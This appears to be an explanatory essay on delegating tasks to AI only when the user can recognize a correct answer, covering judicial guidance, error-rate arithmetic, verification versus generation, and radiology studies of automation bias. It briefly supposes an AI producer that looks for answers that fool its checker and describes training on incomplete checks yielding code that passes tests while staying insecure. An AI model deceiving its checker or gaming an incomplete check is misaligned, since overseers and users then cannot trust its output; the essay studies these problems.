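# Delegating to AI only where the user can recognize a correct answer

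## What does the rule ask of the user, and how good must recognition be?

The recognition rule is common advice to delegate a task to an AI only if you could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. People apply it mostly to large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and they can produce false statements in the same confident, well-formed prose as true ones. A user who knows the subject can discard a false statement, but one who doesn't may pass it on. Under the rule, that second user should get the work done some other way.

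Universities and courts have adopted versions of the rule since 2023, usually as a sentence in a guidance document or a box in a flowchart. Part of its appeal is that it requires little of users, who must assess their own competence honestly but need not understand the model or know how often it errs. Relying on self-assessment is also a weakness, because the rule sets no standard for how good recognition has to be. Someone who spots nine wrong answers in ten and someone who spots four in ten can both sincerely say they would recognize a correct answer.

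### Where the rule came from

The reasoning is about as old as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. OpenAI had trained the chatbot to produce plausible text without any source of truth, so users had little way of telling when it was wrong unless they already knew the answer. In December 2022, a few kinds of task still looked suitable: those where the user could easily check the answer, such as debugging a program; those where truth didn't matter, such as writing fiction; and those where the training data contained something that worked as a source of truth, such as translation. Only the debugging case relies on the user's judgment. The case for translation depends on the model being reliable whoever is reading, a possibility that most later versions of the rule leave out.

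Within days of ChatGPT's release, users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had posted thousands of incorrect answers written with it. The answers had the right style, so experts had to vet them before the site could remove them. The company banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week.

In January 2023 Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who works on AI and data policy, drew a flowchart titled "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?", which Capilano University in Canada reproduces in a library guide. The first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it doesn't, the chart ends at "safe". If it does, the chart ends at "unsafe" for users who lack the expertise to verify the output. Users with that expertise must also be able and willing to take full legal and moral responsibility for any inaccuracies they miss. Use is "possible" only if they meet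 both conditions, and they must still verify every word and sentence of the output.

UNESCO's institute for higher education in Latin America and the Caribbean published a version of the chart in 2023, and universities picked it up from there. The University of Regensburg's *The responsible Use of Generative AI* turns the chart's endpoints into areas of use. Staff and students may brainstorm with AI uncritically. They may have it summarise articles or comment on code if they can check the results and take responsibility for them. They should not use it where nobody independently checks the output, such as in the automatic grading of theses. A redrawn chart from UA Data7, a data science institute at the University of Arizona, is looser. It sends a user who can verify the output and understands the responsibility directly to "Safe to use GPT", with no instruction to verify anything. Tiulkanov's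 chart also required that user to do the checking. Without that requirement, safe use depends largely on whether people who could check an answer do so.

The chart drew criticism almost at once. In February 2023, Purgathofer thought it dangerously simplified, in part because its questions presuppose that every output is either true or false. That works for a claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower, but not for the song ChatGPT wrote in the style of Nick Cave, which Cave hated and which is probably bad rather than false. The objection is fair, and it limits the rule's scope. A user can recognize a correct answer only if "correct" means something for the task, and for a logo or a lyric the only standard may be whether the person who wanted it likes it.

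Later that year an English appeal judge described doing roughly what Tiulkanov recommended. Lord Justice Birss told a Law Society conference on 14 September that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph into a judgment. He had been about to write the same paragraph himself, took full personal responsibility for it, and said that he "could recognise an answer as being acceptable". The fullest account of the speech is the law firm Ashfords' same-day report, *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023). According to Scottish Legal News' *Judge finds ChatGPT ‘jolly useful’*, he also cautioned against relying on such tools without basic knowledge of the subject. The Law Society Gazette has since called his method "an early blueprint" for responsible use.

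Dalton (2023), in *Judge admits using ‘jolly useful’ ChatGPT to write court ruling*, set the story beside that of Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who had filed a brief citing bogus cases from ChatGPT. The court fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Schwartz was a practising lawyer, so legal expertise doesn't explain the difference. Birss already knew the content of his paragraph, but even a trained lawyer can't tell whether an unfamiliar case exists just by reading the citation. Somebody has to look it up, which is quick in a legal database.

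The judiciary of England and Wales issued its first guidance on AI three months after Birss's speech. Lewis Silkin's *Guidance issued for judicial office holders on the use of AI* (2023) lists among its main points a caution against using AI to find new information that nobody can verify. The version now in force, dated 8 October 2025, states the recognition rule nearly word for word. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes AI tools as useful for finding "material you would recognise as correct but have not got to hand" and poor for research into anything new that the judge cannot verify.

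The guidance also requires judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they use or rely on it. They should compare the final material with authoritative legal sources, and they must read the underlying documents themselves. A judge may therefore reasonably hand over a task if they can recognize a correct answer, but must check the result before using it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, leaves the 2025 guidance in place and emphasizes checking. Birss issued it as lead judge for AI, shortly before he became Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. The judiciary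 has also run pilots to find out, among other things, how much human checking the tools need. Even a judge who recognized the paragraph, as Birss did in 2023, would now have to verify it.

People who represent themselves in court now use chatbots, which may be the only source of advice some of them have. The judiciary's guidance observes that they rarely have the skills to verify legal information on their own, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop them from using chatbots for it. A user who can easily ask a lawyer loses little by following the rule, but a litigant without one loses whatever the chatbot would have got right.

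### Three readings of "recognize"

The history already contains different ideas of what recognizing an answer involves, and the set of permitted tasks shifts with each.

Birss described recognition on sight, which means judging an answer by reading it, with no outside source, test or reworking. This takes almost no effort and works as far as the reader's knowledge extends. Past that point the reader can judge only by how the text looks, which is a bad guide with AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists several signs that a party may have used AI to write a submission, including content that seems highly persuasive and well written but on closer inspection contains obvious errors of substance.

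Checking means establishing whether an answer is correct by further work, such as looking up sources, running tests or redoing steps. Tiulkanov's word-by-word verification is one example, and the judges' duty to consult authoritative sources is another. Users can check things they don't already know. A judge who has never heard of a case, for example, can still find it in the law reports. But the user needs to know where to look and what would count as a failure. Checking also takes time, and in the worst case the user has to redo the entire task, so delegating it saves nothing.

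Software can do some of the checking. mySociety, a British civic technology charity, wanted accurate membership lists for the UK's all-party parliamentary groups, which publish them across dozens of websites. Its staff worried that a language model would invent members, and at first they planned to recruit a crowd of people to do the job by hand. Then they wrote code to test whether each name the model extracted appeared on the relevant website. mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* presents this as a task that became suitable for AI once someone had put in the work to build the check. Nobody had to know who belonged to which group. But such code detects only invented names, because members the model missed aren't in the output to be tested. A user who relies on a mechanical check has to judge the check instead of the answer, which means knowing which mistakes it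 can detect and whether those are the ones that matter.

Whether the rule would have let Schwartz delegate his brief depends on what counts as recognition. He could not have spotted the invented citations on sight, but ten minutes of checking would have exposed them. A program that looked up every citation in a database of cases would also have caught them, though it would have accepted a real case that did not support the argument.

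*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes the mechanical reading furthest. It defines a task's verifiability as the relative difficulty and cost of validating its outcome. A person can delegate a highly verifiable task, such as a mathematical proof or formally verified code, without trusting whoever does the work, but open-ended research is hard to verify and so requires either a trustworthy delegate or expensive oversight. The paper also proposes "contract-first decomposition". According to *DelegateEval* (2026), this means repeatedly dividing any subtask whose result is too subjective, too complex or too hard to verify reliably, until automated tests, formal proofs or some comparable method can confirm each piece. Under the plain recognition rule, the user takes the task as given and asks whether they would recognize a correct answer,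 whereas decomposition has them change the task until they would. Some tasks may not divide this neatly, since an argument can be unsound even when each of its paragraphs is sound.

### What checking costs

Checking an answer is not always worth the effort, even when it is possible. mySociety proposes a grid based on how much effort it takes to produce a solution without AI and how much it takes to verify that a solution is correct.

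| | Producing it without AI is cheap | Producing it without AI is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifying it is cheap** | Weak benefits, which may grow at scale: letters, summaries of documents | Significant benefits: much of coding, analysis of huge datasets |
| **Verifying it is expensive** | Have a person do it: a multi-page report that needs fact-checking | Break the verification into smaller problems: the parliamentary membership lists |

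The recognition rule concerns only the difference between the rows. The columns show whether delegation gains the user anything, which the rule leaves out. Birss's paragraph belongs in the top left-hand cell, since he knew what it should contain and was about to write it. It is one of the clearest cases of the rule at work, but delegating it saved only a few minutes of typing. The large gains are on the right, where the user could not easily have produced the answer and is also less likely to have it in mind already.

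The reasoning for the bottom left-hand cell is that a person who writes a report verifies it along the way, because writing and verifying take the same skills. Correcting a report that a model wrote can take longer than writing one, because the person has to check its facts and repair its structure. mySociety gives the example of OpenFun, the group behind LawTrace, a site that gathers legislative information in Taiwan. OpenFun chose to use no AI in the project because accuracy mattered more to its users than convenience.

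Some of the placements are debatable. Summaries appear among the tasks that are easy to verify, but that holds only for someone who has read the original. Anyone else would have to read all of a two-hundred-page document to find out whether its summary leaves out something important. Judges have to read the underlying documents anyway, so a summary saves them less than it seems to. A cell in the grid therefore describes a task together with a particular user. The remark about scale needs a similar qualification. MuckRock, which handles freedom-of-information requests, uses language models to extract data from individual responses, a job that a person can easily do once but that is laborious across the whole collection. Checking the extracted data is likewise easy for one response and laborious for all of them, so somebody has to decide how much to check.

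*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how these costs change over time. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the human cost of verifying it keeps rising because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. For some tasks, verification becomes uneconomic even though it remains technically possible. The model predicts that firms will then deploy work without verifying it, because waiting for humans would forfeit the savings. This is a theoretical result that follows from assumed cost curves, but the pressure it describes is plausible. As AI work gets cheaper, following the rule accounts for a growing share of the total cost of a task.

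### How good recognition has to be

Suppose an AI answers a large number of questions with an error rate of *e*, and a checker accepts or rejects each answer. The checker's catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Both rates matter, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error but would also reject every correct answer, which would make the AI useless.

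Wrong answers that get past the checker make up *e*(1 − *d*) of the total. Correct answers that get past make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides realistic values: experts reviewing an AI's scores for teaching videos had a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 20% wrong, a checker with these rates rejects 88 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones. The checker accepts the other 832 answers, of which 112, or about 13.5%, are wrong. If the AI gets only 2% wrong, the checker accepts about 11 of the 20 wrong answers and 882 of the 980 correct ones, so about 1.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

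The checker's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before anyone checks, the odds that an answer is wrong are *e*/(1 − *e*). Acceptance multiplies those odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which for this checker is 0.56/0.90, or about 0.62, whatever the AI's error rate. Checking therefore cuts the odds of error by a little over a third. The AI's improvement from 20% wrong to 2% wrong divides the odds by about twelve. If *d* and *f* are equal, the checker rejects good and bad answers at the same rate, so the multiplier is 1 and acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

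Turning the formula round gives the catch rate that a user needs in order to keep wrong answers below a chosen share, *t*, of the accepted ones:

$$d = 1-(1-f)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, the requirements look like this.

| Tolerable share of wrong answers among those accepted | Catch rate needed if the AI is wrong 20% of the time | Catch rate needed if the AI is wrong 2% of the time |
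|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | No checking needed |
| 1% | 96% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% |

A catch rate of 44% meets only the target that needs no checking. The table also shows that a low enough error rate can substitute for recognition, a possibility that the 2022 case for translation included and the flowcharts left out. The user then needs some other evidence that the error rate is low. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this when they accept a trustworthy delegate in place of a verifiable result. Taken literally, the recognition rule forbids a user who cannot judge the answer from delegating even to an AI that is almost never wrong.

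These calculations hold *d* fixed while *e* changes, but there is reason to doubt that *d* would stay fixed. A weak system makes many blatant mistakes, which a reader catches easily and developers presumably do too. The errors that remain in a better system may be harder to see. If this checker's catch rate fell from 44% to 10% as the AI improved, it would equal the false-alarm rate, and 2% of the accepted answers would be wrong, the same share as without any checking. The user would still be far better off than with the weaker AI and the higher catch rate, but none of the improvement would come from the user's ability to recognize correct answers, and a growing share of the checker's objections would be to correct answers.

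The number of undetected errors also depends on how many tasks people delegate, and they will delegate more to an AI that is wrong a tenth as often. If users catch 44% of errors, 112 errors go undetected in 10,000 tasks at a 2% error rate, the same number as in 1,000 tasks at a 20% error rate. Each answer is safer, but the total harm is unchanged if the errors are equally serious.

Errors also differ in seriousness, but a single catch rate averages over all of them. A lawyer who notices every misspelt name in a contract can have a high *d* and still miss the one clause that reverses the liability. In practice, the catch rate that matters is the one for damaging errors, and a user's general sense of being able to spot mistakes may come mostly from catching harmless ones.

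### How much error is tolerable

The acceptable share of wrong answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each correct answer the user accepts brings some benefit, and each wrong one does some multiple of that in harm. Leaving aside the time and effort of checking, accepting answers is worthwhile on average as long as the multiple is smaller than the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. With the 20% AI and the checker above, the ratio is 720 to 112, so a missed error may do up to about six times as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the 2% AI, it may do up to about 79 times as much. A clumsy phrase in an internal memo falls within either limit. A wrong drug dose or a fabricated precedent in a court filing could easily do thousands of times more harm than the delegation did good, so even the better AI with this checker is nowhere near good enough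 for those tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues separate two features of a task that affect how much harm a missed error does. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible, while sending the email to an outsider and deleting the database are not. They want stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible tasks. When a task is reversible, the harm from a missed error is limited to roughly the effort of repairing it. The same catch rate may therefore be high enough for a reader supervising an AI that drafts emails but too low if the AI also sends them.

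The last condition in Tiulkanov's chart is responsibility, which makes the user answerable for the errors that get through. Accepting it helps the user catch errors only so far as the prospect of blame makes people read more carefully. It gives the right incentive when the user would suffer from a mistake, as Birss would have from an embarrassing paragraph. But if most of the loss falls on a patient or a litigant, the user's willingness to take responsibility is a weak reason to accept a high share of wrong answers.

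Reversibility helps only if someone finds the mistake in time. An accountant can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet on the day it appears, before it does any harm. Six months later, after three departments have built their budgets on it, the accountant can still correct the figure, but the money has already been spent.

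## When is it easier to recognize a correct answer than to produce one?

Delegating a task to an AI saves effort only if judging the result takes less effort than doing the task. Most people assume it does. A diner can send back an oversalted soup without being able to cook, and an editor can reject a dull novel without being able to write a better one. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a precise version of this assumption since 1971.

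### Hard to find, quick to check

Suppose the task is to write 8051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. The obvious way to do it by hand is to try dividing by each prime in turn: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 22 primes all fail. The 23rd, 83, works, and the other factor is 97. Somebody who receives the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication, without knowing how anyone found it. (There is a shortcut for people who notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). "Hard to find" always means hard by the methods people know.)

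The gap widens as numbers get longer. Dividing by one candidate after another can take around 10<sup>*n*/2</sup> attempts for a number with *n* digits, while multiplying two factors of equal length by the school method takes about *n*²/4 single-digit multiplications. That is up to 100 attempts against 4 multiplications for a 4-digit number, and up to 10<sup>50</sup> against 2,500 for a 100-digit number. Much faster factoring methods exist, but no published method for ordinary computers comes close to the speed of multiplication.

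Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes on an input of length *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that some fast method can answer. The class NP consists of those for which every "yes" has a certificate, extra material that lets a fast method confirm the answer. For example, NP includes the question of whether a given number has a factor between 2 and some limit. If the number is 8051 and the limit is 90, the answer is "yes" and 83 is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can quickly work out the answer needs no certificate.

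The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly (NP) can also be solved quickly (P). Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, so some answers are harder to find than to check, but nobody has published a proof. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". He was writing in late November 2026, after AI systems had settled several related problems within days.

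Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, though RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on its difficulty. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann 2026) reports that no AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA, although the article's headline makes a stronger claim than its text.

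AI has recently supplied examples of answers that were hard to find and quick to check. Number theorists had tried since the 1930s to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would disturb the expected pattern of the primes. An OpenAI proof dated 1 October 2026 rules them out in nine pages. Specialists could follow the proof, and by the end of the month Banks (2026) had written it up at greater length in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* and Kerr (2026) had simplified it in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*.

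Other AI proofs take more work to check. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of a famous conjecture about primes, combined ideas that experts already knew, but they still had to unpack it. About two weeks after its release, they were only starting to get answers, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), so a machine has to check it. A method can be fast by the theorists' definition and still take more steps than any person will carry out.

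Where the check is short, though, delegation works about as well as it can, since the user can check the result of the AI's long search with one multiplication. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, describes AI as bringing most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking encryption.

### When producing is the easy part

Sometimes a correct answer is easier to produce than to recognize. For example, a computer can quickly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by picking two 300-digit primes and multiplying them. Someone who sees only the product can quickly check that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find out, without factoring it, whether it has exactly two prime factors or more. A reader suggested this example in the comments on John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022).

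It is hard to check that a large number is the product of two primes, unless the person who made the number also sends the primes. The checker can then multiply them and test that each is prime. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what comes with it. A drug dose is also hard to check without a source, but if the AI cites the page of the prescribing manual, a nurse can look it up.

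### Confirming a flaw and ruling out flaws

A "no" answer to a question may be hard to confirm even when a "yes" would be easy. If the question is whether a number has factors other than 1 and itself, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms a "yes" for 8051. To confirm by hand that the answer for 8053 is "no", a person has to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. One example proves that something exists, but proving that it doesn't exist usually means ruling out every case. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly, and co-NP for the class whose "no" answers do. Most of them expect the two classes to differ. Some "no" answers are still easy to confirm. Mathematicians have found fast ways to show that even very long numbers are prime, but these rely on number theory that has no counterpart for, say, a contract.

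If an AI reports that a certain input makes a program reveal its users' passwords, a programmer can check by entering that input. A report that no input does this is harder to check because it is a claim about every possible input. Rice's theorem rules out any automatic method that would settle such claims for all programs. According to the newsletter Computer Things, this means there can be no perfect bug finder, although people can still settle the question for particular kinds of program if they put in the work.

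Many ordinary requests call for an answer without a certain kind of flaw. A contract is correct only if no clause harms the client, and a tax return only if it omits no income. A user who rejects answers only after confirming a flaw will almost never reject a correct one, but will accept a flawed one whenever nobody finds the flaw.

### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote his essay against the slogan "verification is easier than generation", which people use to argue that humans can delegate work to AI, including AI safety research. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems act as people intend. He has defended the slogan's claim for years and replied to the essay in the comments.

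Wentworth traced the slogan to NP, and observed that a problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check. The lesson of P ≠ NP is therefore that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which is much less impressive. He gave a counterexample from outside NP. It is easy to write a program that eventually halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing showed this in 1936, and Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* goes through one version of the proof. The most familiar version supposes that some program H always correctly predicts whether a program will halt. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about D either way,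 so H can't exist.

Christiano thought this had little to do with delegation. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make a twelve-inch one without measuring it. If somebody else made a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer would find it very hard to tell whether it was tall enough, but could ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter suggested demanding a proof with the program and rejecting any proof that was too hard to follow.

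Users who send back answers they doubt will reject some correct ones, which is tolerable when another attempt costs a few cents. This method doesn't catch wrong answers that look clearly right.

Wentworth replied that a checker has to cope with whatever answers arrive, and a producer who wants to deceive will look for ones that fool both the checker's method and the checker's own judgment. He also thought that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people mostly outsource tasks whose results they can check. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence.

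Christiano answered that nobody would write papers on those terms either. In his view, delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right for a producer who fears getting caught, but the threat doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and a patient would want more than a meaningful chance that somebody catches a wrong dose.

Christiano put more weight on the difference between finding a flaw and confirming one. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so AI systems can search for flaws and people can judge their reports. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognize even after someone pointed it out.

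Wentworth replied that he would expect not to notice such counterexamples if they existed, and that even one in plain view would be hard to confirm. That nobody has seen any is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. He cited juries as indirect evidence. Their unreliability suggested to him that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who correctly explains the flaw in another lawyer's case. Another commenter objected that juries may also go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them.

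Christiano's last answer was that difficulty comes in degrees. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognize, and see whether they find any. In software, someone who claims to have found a hole can also test the claim by using it to attack the system, even if nobody else follows the reasoning. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody explained them.

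Christiano's argument is stronger for software, because a successful attack is hard to dispute. Wentworth's point carries more weight where nobody can demonstrate a failure so clearly. He gave an example in the comments on a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that the company can't test repeatedly, and the product fails. Even in hindsight, a worker may be unable to tell whether his own part was sound.

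Another reader raised a different problem to Christiano. People can fix the flaws an AI reports, but its reports never establish that no flaws remain. A long search that finds nothing offers some reassurance, but only to the extent that the same searcher has reliably found flaws in the past.

### "Easier than producing" and "easy"

Wentworth's 2024 essay applied the argument to household goods. He expected that if he closely researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find a flaw that he had never thought to look for and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers who don't know to look for a flaw can't reward the firms that avoid it, so firms have little reason to try. Testing this claim would take deep research into many products. One commenter reported roughly the opposite experience, that learning more about popular items mostly revealed good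 points.

Wentworth's example is evidence that checking a refrigerator is hard, but making one can still be much harder. Even if buyers end up with a mediocre refrigerator, buying it is far easier than building one. A study that takes 1,000 hours to carry out and 50 hours to check is much easier to check than to produce, but a reader with one free evening still can't check it. To follow the recognition rule, users need to be able to check the answer with the time and knowledge they have, however long it took to produce.

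In one sense, checking an answer is never harder than producing one. A commenter on Wentworth's first essay pointed out that, for a fixed question, the checker can always run the producer's own method and compare the results. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a related result about statements that describe what a program does. If there are finitely many possible statements, finding true ones and checking given ones are equivalent problems. If there are infinitely many, finding is harder. Neither argument helps much when a person is checking a more capable AI, because they can't rerun the AI's method in their head.

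AI has also made research papers faster to produce than to check. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now generate a full paper, with figures and citations, in minutes, while each submission still takes a reviewer hours. This may not trouble a single user, who compares a day of checking with the month it would have taken to write the paper, but it is a serious problem for a journal that receives ten times as many submissions.

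### Which everyday tasks qualify

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. That check is incomplete, though, because the layperson can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

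Tasks like these differ in whether the user can state the goal, whether the answer can come with a short proof that it is correct, how soon a mistake shows, and whether something important could be missing without anyone noticing.

| Task | Stated goal | Short certificate | Feedback | Would an omission show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a Sudoku | Yes | The completed grid | Immediate | Yes |
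| Tracing a quotation to its source | Yes | A page reference | Within minutes | Yes |
| Repairing a program that crashes on one file | Yes | None needed | Immediate | No, the repair may break something else |
| Listing a medicine's interactions | Yes | A source for each one listed | Slow, and possibly through harm | No |
| Proposing a healthy diet | Roughly | None | After years | No |
| Choosing the best refrigerator for a household | Only in part | None | After months or years | No |

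The refrigerator is at the bottom because the buyer can't fully say what "best" means. Wentworth wrote that even a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator suited his long-term values wouldn't help him, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones. Another commenter contrasted this with counting the solutions of a logical formula, where the answer may be impractically slow to check but everyone agrees on what would make it correct.

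Users can sometimes move a task up the table. Wei notes that work done in advance can make answers much easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests does for code. The refrigerator buyer could instead ask for the model with the lowest listed energy use that fits a 60-centimetre gap, and check the reply against a shop's website. The risk is that the new request may leave out something the buyer cares about, such as noise.

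### What AI learns fastest

Wei is mainly concerned with how AI improves. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so they need a way to score the attempts. Wei therefore proposes, as a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

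He lists five properties that make a task suitable. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and a computer can run many checks at once. The result closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by proposing candidates and scoring them.

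As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI had solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument, because researchers have few good measurements of progress on tasks they can't score. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit his prediction well.

Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", performing much better on verifiable tasks than on others. If Wei is right, the recognition rule also tends to select tasks that the AI is likely to do well, because the tasks users can easily check tend to be those on which developers could train it most effectively. Where answers are hard to score, the AI has probably had less useful practice, and users are less likely to notice its mistakes.

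Developers can sometimes check answers that users can't. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that people can verify without extra information, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from problems that developers can verify only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Developers can train a model on thousands of competition problems with known answers, and it can become very good at solving them. A user who brings it a new problem has no answer key, so the rule may forbid delegating a task that the model does very well.

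An incomplete check can make a flawed answer look correct. If developers score code only by whether it runs and gives the right output, training can make a model much better at writing working programs without making those programs any more secure. A user who tries the program will see that it works and have no reason to suspect a security flaw in the login page.

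## Does expertise let people catch AI errors?

A security expert would probably inspect the login page anyway, and the recognition rule assumes that such experts will notice the AI's errors. The most direct tests of this assumption come from radiology, because researchers can show a trainee and a specialist the same scan with the same wrong advice.

### Wrong advice at different levels of experience

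*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers controlled. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the share fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced.

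Those results give approximate catch and false-alarm rates. A reader who gets a mammogram wrong after a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the false-alarm rate was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced one. A reader who gets a mammogram right after a wrong suggestion must also have rejected it, so the catch rates were at least 20% and 46%, and possibly higher because a reader might reject the AI's category and then pick another wrong one. For inexperienced readers the two rates may have been about equal, in which case their agreement with the AI gave no information about whether it was right. Agreement from a very experienced reader cut the odds that the AI was wrong by at least a third. That is useful, and similar to the performance of the experts who reviewed AI scores for teaching videos, but it is far from reliable recognition.

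The experiment doesn't show how the same readers would have done without advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with commercial software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, in 20 scans. They each read every scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, the middle three were certified radiologists, and the three most experienced were certified neuroradiologists.

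Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared how well 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones could decide whether X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. They also used a real AI, which had done well in the laboratory but was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant judged three examinations, first without the AI's feedback and then with it.

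*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sound in one version and deliberately wrong in the other. Each resident saw only one version.

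| Material | What the figures show | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Falsely marked spots that readers rated as certainly normal, without the AI and then with it | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Arm and hand X-rays | Correct diagnoses before and after wrong AI feedback | 59.0% → 49.4% | No such group | 68.6% → 64.3% |
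| Written breast cases | Correct decisions about what to do next, with a sound estimate and with a wrong one | 77.3% → 45.3% | No such group | 90.7% → 89.3% |

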